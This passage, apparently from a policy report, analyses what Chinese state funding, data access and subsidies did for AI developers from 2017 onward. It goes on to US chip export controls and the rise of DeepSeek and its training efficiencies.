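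Guidance funds were the plan's main link to private firms. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) uses hundreds of Chinese-language documents to describe how these funds work.

1. The city takes one yuan from its budget, puts it into a new AI fund and sets out to raise three more from outside investors. This is a typical ratio, since most funds plan to raise 70% to 80% of their money from outside.
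2. To attract investors, the city offers to give up some of its own return or to cover their losses. The outside money, known as "social capital", often comes from state-owned companies and banks.
3. The fund's manager, which may be a professional firm or a body set up by the city, puts the four yuan into a smaller fund that specialises in AI. The city may require this sub-fund to invest half its money locally.
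4. The sub-fund buys a stake in a speech-recognition company. Guidance funds usually take noncontrolling stakes, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020).
5. The company spends the money on engineers, computers, marketing or offices. The investment is not reserved for research.
6. If the company succeeds, the sub-fund can sell its stake at a profit, and the investors share the proceeds.

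Government money could stall before it reached companies. When national auditors checked a sample of provincial venture-capital guidance funds in 2018, one in six had never made an outside investment. Private investors often stayed away. In four funds run by Shandong province, the government and provincial state-owned enterprises supplied about 81% of the capital. A Chinese market-research firm reported that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies, so some fund managers bought stakes in businesses that barely qualified.

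Young companies had particular trouble getting money. According to 2018 figures, only 6% of guidance-fund investments went to seed-stage firms and 19% to start-ups, while 42% went to expanding firms and 31% to mature ones. Officials who manage public money have good reason to prefer safe companies, because they are held responsible for losses and gain little from big successes. Luong and colleagues still think the funds are very likely better than direct handouts, and found that some of the more disciplined funds successfully raised and invested large sums.

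Little of the money went toward one of the gaps named in the plan. By early 2018 China's national chip fund had invested in only one designer of graphics processors, the main chips used to train AI models, and that company's technology was at least ten years behind the leaders. Meanwhile, China was investing more than $40 billion in memory chips and chip factories, where the technology was more mature. Triolo and Goodrich saw no comparable effort to catch up in processors for AI.

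### How much the state spent

Government guidance funds had the largest announced figures and the widest gap between the money announced and the money raised. By early 2020, there were 1,741 funds across all industries, and they had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). The amount raised is uncertain. The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* cites one database that put it at 4 trillion yuan in June 2019 and another that put it at 2 trillion.

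*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated how much of this capital reached AI companies in 2018. It started with 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other advanced technology, with targets totalling $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 would have had at most $209 billion. If they had invested a fifth of that in a year, as the national chip fund did, they would have spent about $40 billion. Acharya and Arnold then assumed, generously, that AI's share was twice as high as in state research programmes. The resulting estimate was between $2 billion and $8 billion, or roughly 1% of the announced total, and they suspected the true amount was lower.

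Acharya and Arnold estimated research spending separately. China's finance ministry reported about $63 billion of public spending on civilian research and development in 2018, but not how much went to AI. They estimated AI's share from project descriptions in two large funding programmes and assumed it was the same elsewhere. The result depended heavily on the definition of AI. In one programme, 22 of 594 projects counted as AI under a strict standard, and 85 under a generous one that included much of robotics and "smart" infrastructure. Military research was even harder to estimate because China doesn't publish its military research budget. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most about $10 billion. They were more confident that it didn't spend tens of billions.

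Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, looked instead for Chinese spending comparable with American budgets. They used the US government's definition of AI research, which counts most robotics separately, and found only $138 million in three Chinese programmes. This figure is a lower bound, since most of China's civilian research budget lay outside these programmes. They considered it impossible to produce a credible national total.

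| Spending | Period | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese public AI research (Acharya and Arnold) | 2018 | A few billion dollars, at most closer to $10 billion | Civilian and military |
| Chinese public AI research (Colvin and colleagues) | 2018 | At least $138 million | Three civilian programmes |
| Guidance-fund investment in AI (Acharya and Arnold) | 2018 | At most $8 billion | Stakes in companies, mostly not research |
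| US federal non-defence AI research (Colvin and colleagues) | Fiscal 2020 | $974 million | Budget estimate |
| US Defense Department AI research (Acharya and Arnold) | Fiscal 2020 | About $4 billion | Planned spending |

The two governments were therefore probably spending amounts of the same order of magnitude on AI research. The comparison is rough because the American figures are for a later year, and the Pentagon's planned spending had risen from about $1.4 billion the year before. The American figure of $974 million covers the whole civilian government, while the Chinese figure of $138 million covers only a small part of China's, so the ratio between them does not show a sevenfold American lead.

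Private investment was probably larger than public research spending, but the data on private investment conflict. The research firm CB Insights estimated that China received 48% of equity investment in AI in 2017 and the United States 38%. The Wuzhen Institute, a think tank connected to the Chinese government, reported in January 2018 that China still lagged in private investment. An estimate for one year doesn't show which country had invested more over time, and investment in start-ups excludes what large companies spend on their own laboratories. Alibaba alone planned to invest $15 billion in a research academy with a strong focus on AI. This was more than the highest estimate of annual public spending on AI research, but it was spread over several years and also covered other fields.

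### A command or a signal

State investment explains much of China's position in AI by 2020 if the 2017 plan built the industry, but the plan may have changed little if private firms were already building it. The argument that the plan worked as a command rests mainly on how quickly and widely government bodies responded. Ministries, provinces and cities issued their own plans within months, and Triolo and Goodrich described the Chinese effort as the most ambitious and best funded of any government that had made AI a priority. The state was also seeking more influence over large technology companies. Ding mentions Communist Party committees inside firms and "special management shares", small holdings that carry extra rights.

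The case for seeing the plan as a signal rests on timing. Triolo and Goodrich argue that the government was benefiting from a surge of private investment already well under way. They rank the big internet companies first among the sources of growth, followed by entrepreneurs, many of them educated abroad, then a broader rush of start-ups, and finally companies that grew out of government research institutes. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), written within two weeks of the plan's release, reports that nearly every mid-sized technology company in China already seemed to want its own self-driving car.

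Ding agrees that the plan formalised existing work and rejects the idea of a single programme run from the top. In his account, agencies, companies, universities and local governments each pursued their own interests under the same slogan. He also tried to measure China's starting position with an index of chips, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to tie. Ding calls the index a first attempt and puts little weight on the exact scores.

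The timing is good evidence that the plan didn't start the industry. It is much weaker evidence about the plan's later effects, because both studies appeared within eight months of its release, and Triolo and Goodrich expected public investment to take time to pay off. Signaling Beijing's priorities can also move a lot of money. Alibaba and Baidu hardly needed the signal, but local officials responded to it, which helps explain why places with few AI companies set up AI funds.

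State direction could have made the most difference where private firms were not already investing, above all in basic research and advanced chips. Planners targeted both, but the national chip fund put most of its effort elsewhere, and Acharya and Arnold found that public AI research probably focused heavily on applied work. The early evidence therefore suggests that state direction worked more as a signal than as a command, except perhaps in surveillance, where the state was itself a major customer. Finding out whether subsidised firms later did better than others would require data on the firms themselves.

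### How Washington responded

American officials and commentators often treated the announcements as actual spending. In July 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say whether she meant research spending or public money, and her method is not public, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's $4 billion research budget. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* later contrasted her forecast with CSET's much lower estimate.

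Others compared Tianjin's $15 billion fund with annual US federal research spending. Colvin and colleagues called this comparison misleading because Tianjin's figure was a local government's announcement, not a record of money paid out, and apparently covered more than one year and more than research. Such mistakes can affect the race, since in the 2013 model a leader that underestimates its lead takes fewer precautions than its actual lead would allow.

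The first broad federal response was the American AI Initiative, which President Trump launched by executive order in February 2019. He told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to make more government data and computing power available to researchers, but the order provided no new money. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era.

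The US government also acted directly against Chinese companies. It had already blocked a Chinese attempt to buy Lattice Semiconductor, an American maker of reprogrammable chips. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to obtain a licence before selling to them. They included the computer-vision companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision, as well as iFlytek. The department cited their role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not their progress in AI, but the listing also restricted companies that Beijing had chosen to support. Hikvision and iFlytek were both on the planning commission's project list for 2018, and iFlytek belonged to the national team.

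## 2017–2022: What state money did for Chinese developers

By 2022, Chinese companies were among the world's leaders in facial recognition, but no Chinese language model matched the best American ones. The State Council's 2017 plan had made both technologies priorities. To measure what state support contributed, economists have to estimate how the same companies would have fared without it, which they cannot observe.

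### The problem of proof

Suppose a city gives grants to ten AI start-ups, and three years later they have twice as many products as the city's other start-ups. The grants may have helped, but the comparison overstates their effect if officials picked companies that were about to grow anyway, and understates it if they picked struggling companies to save jobs.

Researchers can try to correct for this by matching each recipient with a company that looked similar beforehand but got no grant. Matching works only if they can see everything that influenced the officials' choice. If a programme scores its applicants, researchers can instead compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be nearly identical. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) reviews research on Innofund, a Chinese government fund for small technology companies, and points out that the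 choice of method can determine the result. Guo, Guo and Jiang used matching and found that recipients later registered more patents, sold more new products and exported more. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants on either side of the cut-off, and found no improvement in survival, patents or venture funding.

Many studies of Chinese policy use a third method, difference-in-differences. If supported companies go from 10 products to 16 while others go from 8 to 11, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 products. Comparing growth removes any fixed advantage the supported companies had from the start. The method assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without support. Researchers can't prove this, but they can make it more plausible by showing that the groups grew in parallel beforehand.

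*Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes the systematic study of Chinese industrial policy as "still in its infancy". The few studies that deal specifically with AI compare companies or cities within China, so they provide little direct evidence of China's position relative to the United States.

### Police contracts and data

The most convincing evidence concerns access to government data rather than money. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts from police departments and other public security agencies. A company with such a contract works with video from street cameras, and possibly with photographs labelled with people's names. It can use this data to train an algorithm that follows a face from one camera to the next, then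 adapt the algorithm for a shop that wants to track its customers. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

A police contract could also hurt a company's commercial business, since its engineers would have less time to write software for shops. To find out which effect was larger, Beraja and colleagues matched 7,837 facial-recognition companies with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's products in a government register of new software and major upgrades, and used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer.

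They could not see how much data each company received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that governments in each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) had bought, relative to its population. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. Because every company in the comparison had won a police contract, any benefit common to all such contracts, such as prestige, cancels out. The table, calculated from their results, gives the estimated increase in a company's commercial products since just before its first police contract.

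| Time since first contract | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

After three years, the difference is a 20.2% increase over the pre-contract number of commercial products. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so the extra police work did not displace commercial software.

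Companies grew about three-quarters as much after a data-scarce contract as after a data-rich one, so the additional data can't explain that portion of the growth. Income, reputation or experience from the contract could explain it. But a company may also win its first police contract just as it is ready to expand, so the evidence that contracts cause growth without the additional data is weaker than the evidence that the data adds to it.

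Stronger companies tended to win the data-rich contracts. They were about two and a half years older on average than the winners of other contracts, had $35 million in capital compared with $20 million, and had already released 27 software products compared with 21. These gaps matter less because the method compares each company with its own past, and the two groups had grown at similar rates before their contracts. The result also held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may matter most, and without contracts from a company's home province. Still, police in heavily monitored cities may have recognised which companies were about to grow quickly, and checks on past growth cannot rule that out.

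Counting products is also a crude way to measure innovation, although the result held when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases. Their model identified a product's intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. More importantly, they measured the effect of data on the companies that received it. If those companies took business from rivals without police contracts, the industry as a whole gained less than they did. Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that selective access to data could discourage new competitors.

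In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) credits this study and a companion paper with the first evidence that government purchases of AI software have important benefits for commercial AI. An earlier version of the study, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but also distort innovation, draw resources away from other uses and infringe civil liberties.

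### The state as venture capitalist

Guidance funds gave the state a more direct way to choose companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds. It found that 9,623 AI companies received a total of $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

That averages about $8 billion a year, which matches the top of Acharya and Arnold's range for guidance-fund investment in AI companies in 2018 (their estimate of public research spending is separate), but the annual amounts grew steadily from 2015. The total also depends heavily on the definition of AI. Beraja and colleagues counted a company as AI if its registered business description included terms such as "robotics", "automation" or "big data", which included about 1.4 million Chinese companies. By this definition, AI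 companies received 23% of government funds' investment and 21% of private funds' investment, so government funds favoured AI only slightly more than private funds did, despite the official emphasis on it.

Private and government funds differed more in where they invested. Private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces, while government funds spread their investments roughly in line with where AI companies were and somewhat favoured poorer provinces. Government funds also backed companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times more software than government-backed ones.

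Software output at the government-backed companies then grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than at the privately backed ones, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total. The growth rate overstates the government-backed companies' gains because they started from so little. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500% and adds 10 products, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400% but adds 24.

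Government investment may also have attracted private money. Both the government and private investors funded 4,115 of the AI companies, and the government invested first in about 71% of those founded after 2010. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company than when government money had reached it through another fund. The difference was larger for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors were responding more to the government's choice of company than to its money.

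Officials may have known about promising local companies that distant investors had missed. Investors may also have expected a company with official backing to win contracts and permits more easily, in which case a government stake would attract capital even if officials had no talent for picking companies. Beraja and colleagues say they can't identify the exact mechanism, and that corruption may play a part.

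Their study is descriptive, so it doesn't establish how the same companies would have done without government money. The investment data may also over-represent successful deals, because much of it comes from the funds themselves. Still, the high growth rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply wasted the money. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to determine whether the results justified the cost.

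### Cash for listed companies

Cash subsidies have a worse record. Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the subsidies they receive. Annual subsidies to companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter and colleagues used disclosures from this period to compare each company's subsidies with its total factor productivity, which is roughly the part of its sales that its workers, capital and materials don't explain.

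Larger and more profitable companies received more subsidies, but so did less productive ones. Subsidies were followed by slightly lower productivity. Those labelled as support for research and innovation had no detectable effect on productivity or on companies' research spending. Employment rose a little in the year of a subsidy and tended to fall a year later, which suggests that some companies hired temporarily to qualify.

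Interviews with managers and consultants in three eastern cities help explain this. Companies increasingly rely on brokers who find subsidies, prepare the applications and take a share of the money. The managers may barely know which programme the money comes from or what the programme is meant to achieve. Even when a subsidy is reserved for research, it can let a company spend its own research budget on something else.

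Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, and it covers much more than AI. Hikvision and iFlytek were listed in Shenzhen, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were listed abroad or in Hong Kong, and most AI start-ups were not listed. The data also leave out cheap loans, equity stakes and government purchases. Sales are a poor measure of progress for a company that may spend years on research before it has much to sell. The study is therefore better evidence that officials often allocated grants badly than that every AI grant failed.

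Research on Made in China 2025, a manufacturing plan from 2015, gives similar results. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) used difference-in-differences to compare listed companies targeted by the plan with other listed companies. According to a summary of the published version by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy, the targeted companies were already more productive and more subsidised before the plan. Afterwards, they spent a larger share of their money on research but had no clear gains in patents or productivity. A simple comparison of the two groups would have wrongly attributed the targeted companies' earlier advantages to the plan.

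*Picking winners in China* is somewhat more favourable to subsidies. It finds that they promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced companies' economic performance in those industries and others. A government that cares more about catching up than about profit might accept that trade-off. It may also care about market share, which subsidies can sometimes increase. Research that Branstetter and colleagues review found that Chinese shipbuilding subsidies greatly increased output and global market share but did little for long-term profits or innovation.

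### The AI pilot zones

The pilot zones that the science ministry began designating in 2019 look like a better test of AI policy, because some cities joined and others did not. Peng and Cai, in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, compared 283 cities from 2010 to 2023. They found that becoming a pilot zone raised a city's score on a composite index of resilience to shocks by 0.038 and improved every component of the index.

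The first pilot zones included Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, which already had many of China's technology companies and universities, so the selection was far from random. Difference-in-differences accounts for these cities' fixed advantages, but not for the possibility that they were advancing faster than other cities for reasons unrelated to the policy. The pandemic began within a year of the first designations, and cities with large digital industries may have coped better with it whether or not they were pilot zones.

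The zones also brought official attention and resources, so their effects are not necessarily effects of AI. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, which counts 18 zones, uses them to argue that companies' use of AI makes sudden falls in their share prices less likely. Peng and Cai use them to measure what AI does for cities. The designations can't isolate the effect of AI in either study if they also changed funding, regulation and investors' expectations. When researchers test many outcomes on the same small group of cities, some results will also look significant by chance.

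China also has a separate set of pilot zones for applying AI in industry. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* uses them to study the quantity and quality of innovation in cities, an outcome closer to what the 2017 plan was meant to achieve. It has the same selection problem, since the pilot cities differed from other cities before they were chosen. City-level data also can't show whether local developers trained better models. A city can register more patents because its factories install more robots, or because developers moved there from a neighbouring city.

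### Why vision and language diverged

The police-contract study best explains why Chinese companies did so well in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. The state was a large customer and had data that companies could not easily get elsewhere. By 2018, algorithms from the Chinese company Yitu ranked at or near the top of accuracy tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The technology also spread well beyond policing. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists government involvement and access to data among the factors behind CloudWalk's facial recognition for cash machines and behind a system that dispenses toilet paper at Beijing's Temple of Heaven.

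Much of this spending began before the 2017 plan, when the State Council already claimed that China led in visual recognition. Government agencies had bought about 1,900 facial-recognition systems or services and 755,000 surveillance cameras by 2014, according to Beraja and colleagues. Chinese companies may also have faced less competition for this kind of work. In June 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft said they would not sell facial recognition to American police, at least temporarily.

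In a summary of their work for VoxChina, a website on the Chinese economy, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argue that the data the state collects and provides contribute to China's leadership in AI more generally. It is doubtful that the argument extends from facial recognition to AI as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that institutional and technical obstacles still kept government bodies in other sectors from sharing data efficiently with companies. Even in policing, hardware and software problems limited how well automated camera systems worked.

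Developers trained large language models, the basis of today's frontier models, mostly on web pages, books and computer code, so police contracts supplied little useful data. They also needed thousands of advanced chips at once for research that might not lead to a product for years. Before 2022, no Chinese agency was buying general-purpose text generation on anything like the scale on which police forces bought facial recognition. Grants and venture funds could pay for some of the work, but they did not come with a supply of data or a ready customer.

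OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion, almost a year later. Size alone is a poor measure of quality, and direct comparisons were rare because companies tested their models on different tasks and in different languages. In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University published a comparison of 30 language models, tested mostly in English. It included GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, but an OpenAI model was the most accurate overall. The gap might have been smaller on tests in Chinese.

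Two technologies are too few to prove that state demand made the difference. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and American companies had more money and computing power to develop it. Those advantages might have put them ahead even if Chinese agencies had been eager to buy language models. Speech recognition, however, fits the pattern of state demand. Courts used iFlytek's system in criminal hearings, and the State Council had also claimed a Chinese lead in that field in 2017.

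### WuDao and the people from Tsinghua

China's state-backed laboratories worked on language models too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city of Beijing, brought together more than 100 researchers to build a series of large models called WuDao. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the project. In June 2021, BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and could work with both text and images.

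WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it used only some of them for each piece of text, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters. This made the comparison misleading, though some commentators took it as a sign that China had overtaken the United States. BAAI reported record results on nine benchmarks, but the model never became a widely used product. A public institute could build a very large model without having customers whose complaints would help improve it.

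WuDao's main legacy was people and companies. Researchers from a Tsinghua laboratory, with Tang among the leading figures, had founded Zhipu in 2019, and several of them worked on WuDao. Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, also took part. Two of the eleven leading developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, therefore have roots in the same network of public institutions. BAAI also assembled a large collection of Chinese training text and shared part of it with others.

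The state can't take all the credit. Yang had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and Tsinghua was a leading university long before the 2017 plan. Nobody knows how many of these researchers would have built language models at a private company if BAAI had not existed. But BAAI gave them a chance to train very large models when few Chinese companies were trying to, and that experience is hard to get from published papers.

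Zhipu, a start-up, paid for the computing power used to train GLM-130B, a model that Tsinghua researchers developed in 2022 and released for others to download. Public money had helped to educate those researchers, so counting only government spending on the model would miss most of what the state contributed.

In other cases, the state provided computing power directly. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen, provided a cluster of Huawei chips for PanGu-α. It also worked with Baidu on a 260-billion-parameter model that Baidu announced in December 2021. Neither model matched the best American ones, but Chinese engineers gained practice in large-scale training from both, and they trained PanGu-α without American processors.

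### Where state support worked

The evidence that government data helped companies is stronger than the evidence that government demand did. In the police-contract study, companies with similar contracts but different access to data developed at different rates, and this finding held up against several alternative explanations. Companies also grew after winning police contracts of all kinds, which suggests that demand helped, but this growth may partly reflect the timing of the contracts. An effect of demand would still fit the broader record, in which Chinese companies did best where public agencies were buying. Data and demand also reinforced each other, since a company usually got the data by selling to the agency that held it.

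The case that state money helped developers through talent and infrastructure rests on the histories of a few laboratories and companies, without a comparison group. Those histories are worth taking seriously because they trace specific researchers from Tsinghua and BAAI to important developers and identify particular models trained on the state's computers. But they can't establish whether another yuan for BAAI would have achieved more than another yuan for universities or private companies.

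There is little evidence that officials were good at choosing companies that would succeed. Cash subsidies went disproportionately to less productive companies, and Made in China 2025 mostly targeted companies that were already ahead. Government venture funds did better, perhaps because they shared in the profits or because their choices reassured private investors. The companies they backed grew fast, but this doesn't establish that the funds' money caused the growth. None of the research identifies a government fund that turned a company overlooked by private investors into a leading language-model developer.

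The state therefore helped China more in facial recognition than in the general-purpose models now at the centre of the race. In the terms of the 2013 race model, state support had done little by late 2022 to shrink the American lead that matters most for the control of advanced AI, though it had helped train some of the people who would try to close that lead.

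## 2022–January 2025: Chip controls, ChatGPT and the rise of DeepSeek

In October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government restricted China's supply of chips for training large AI models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that matched OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had no state investors and trained on American chips, so its success is hard to explain for people who credit Chinese industrial policy or who trusted the export controls to work.

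### What the chip rules capped

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions at once:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its processing score, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more.

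A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8), which are shorter and less precise. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, said it would presume that most applications should be denied.

The condition on data transfer limited the rule to chips suited to large clusters. Developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. Some gaming chips could score above 4,800, but the rule did not cover them because their connections were slow.

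The bureau gave mainly military reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's goal, set in the 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment to make it harder for China to produce such chips itself.

Nvidia's A100 was just over the limit on processing and exactly at the limit on data transfer. The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, and Nvidia had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at stake, according to Fortune (2023). It cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. A spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022) said that buyers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similarly modified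 version of the newer H100. The table uses Nvidia's specifications, and density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | Data transfer (GB/s) | Processing score | Density | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
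| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No (not yet on sale) | No |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on data transfer, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a limit on density, the score divided by the chip's area. Without this limit, a manufacturer could sell a powerful chip as two smaller ones for buyers to reconnect. Each half would have half the score but the same density. Export Compliance Daily reported a density threshold of 5.92, with weaker controls on some chips below it. CSET notes that the new criteria also covered powerful gaming chips, which aren't needed to train frontier models.

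Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold at which the weaker controls applied to chips of its density. The H20 was much slower than the H800 at training models, but its fast memory made it useful for running them after training.

Two later rules dealt with other ways around the limits. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Chinese companies such as Huawei could design processors but depended on foreign suppliers for this memory. In January 2025 the department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which extended licensing requirements to nearly the whole world. Close allies would have been largely exempt, while most other countries would have faced caps on the computing power they could import, partly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through them.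 In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### China after ChatGPT

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describe Chinese AI policy as a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. From 2020 to late 2022 leaders felt strong, because Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy was recovering well from the first lockdowns. The government stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and introduced rules for recommendation algorithms.

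ChatGPT showed how far behind Chinese developers were in language models, and it came out at a difficult time for China. Economic growth fell to about 3% in 2022, people protested against the Zero COVID lockdowns, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. It was still unclear how much damage the US chip controls would do.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, at first continued as before. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data was true and accurate, which is practically impossible. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied for changes. The final version in July was considerably softer, although it still required political control of models' output to the public. The National Development and Reform Commission, whose main concern is economic growth, was the second of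 seven agencies to sign it. The government also put off a general AI law. In 2024, companies filed 238 generative AI services with the regulator, up from 64 in 2023.

The cycle fits these years well, but it is based on only a few turns. Technological confidence and the economy rose and fell together until 2025, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. The softer rules also mattered more to some developers than to others, because the final version exempted research that did not provide services to the public.

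Baidu offered its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023, and China's other big internet companies soon had their own models. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI that year. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, started Lightyear but withdrew within months, and Meituan took the company over. By mid-2024 China had seven prominent start-ups working on large models.

Many of the newcomers copied the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and concentrated on products. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, criticised this in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that after ChatGPT, investors and large companies had thought the gap too big to close, and so had chosen applications over research.

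### DeepSeek's money, people and chips

Liang already ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. By mid-2022 it had bought more than 10,000 A100s and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which cites the Financial Times. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had as many of these chips. The purchases were legal because the first chip rule was still months away.

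In Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said he set up DeepSeek as a separate company because its models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until outside investors joined in 2026.

DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said nobody on the team behind V2, the model it released in May 2024, had returned to China from abroad. Any employee could use the company's chips to try an idea without asking permission. One of V2's main innovations began as a young researcher's idea, and a team spent months making it work.

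DeepSeek also obtained H800s. IGCC, a University of California research institute, points out that the company could legally buy them until October 2023. DeepSeek's total number of chips is disputed. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel guessed upwards of 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper family, about 24 times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, alleged that DeepSeek had more advanced chips in violation of the export rules, and Elon Musk appeared to agree, according to Fortune (2025). Patel's guess, even if right, doesn't prove Wang's allegation, because the H800 and H20 are also Hopper chips and were legal to buy at the time.

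### How V3 and R1 saved computing

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes many ways of getting more out of limited hardware.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many of its parameters are divided into groups called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses the eight with the highest scores, plus a part that handles every token. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek's software therefore slightly lowers the scores of overused experts and raises those of underused ones. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, which can make the model worse.

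A language model stores information about earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess it for each new word. DeepSeek's V3 compresses this information. According to ChinaTalk's translation, this method reduced memory use in V2 to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. The savings come mainly when people use the model.

Most of DeepSeek-V3's heavy calculations use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, so the engineers scaled them in small groups and kept sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. On two smaller models, the method changed the training error by less than 0.25%.

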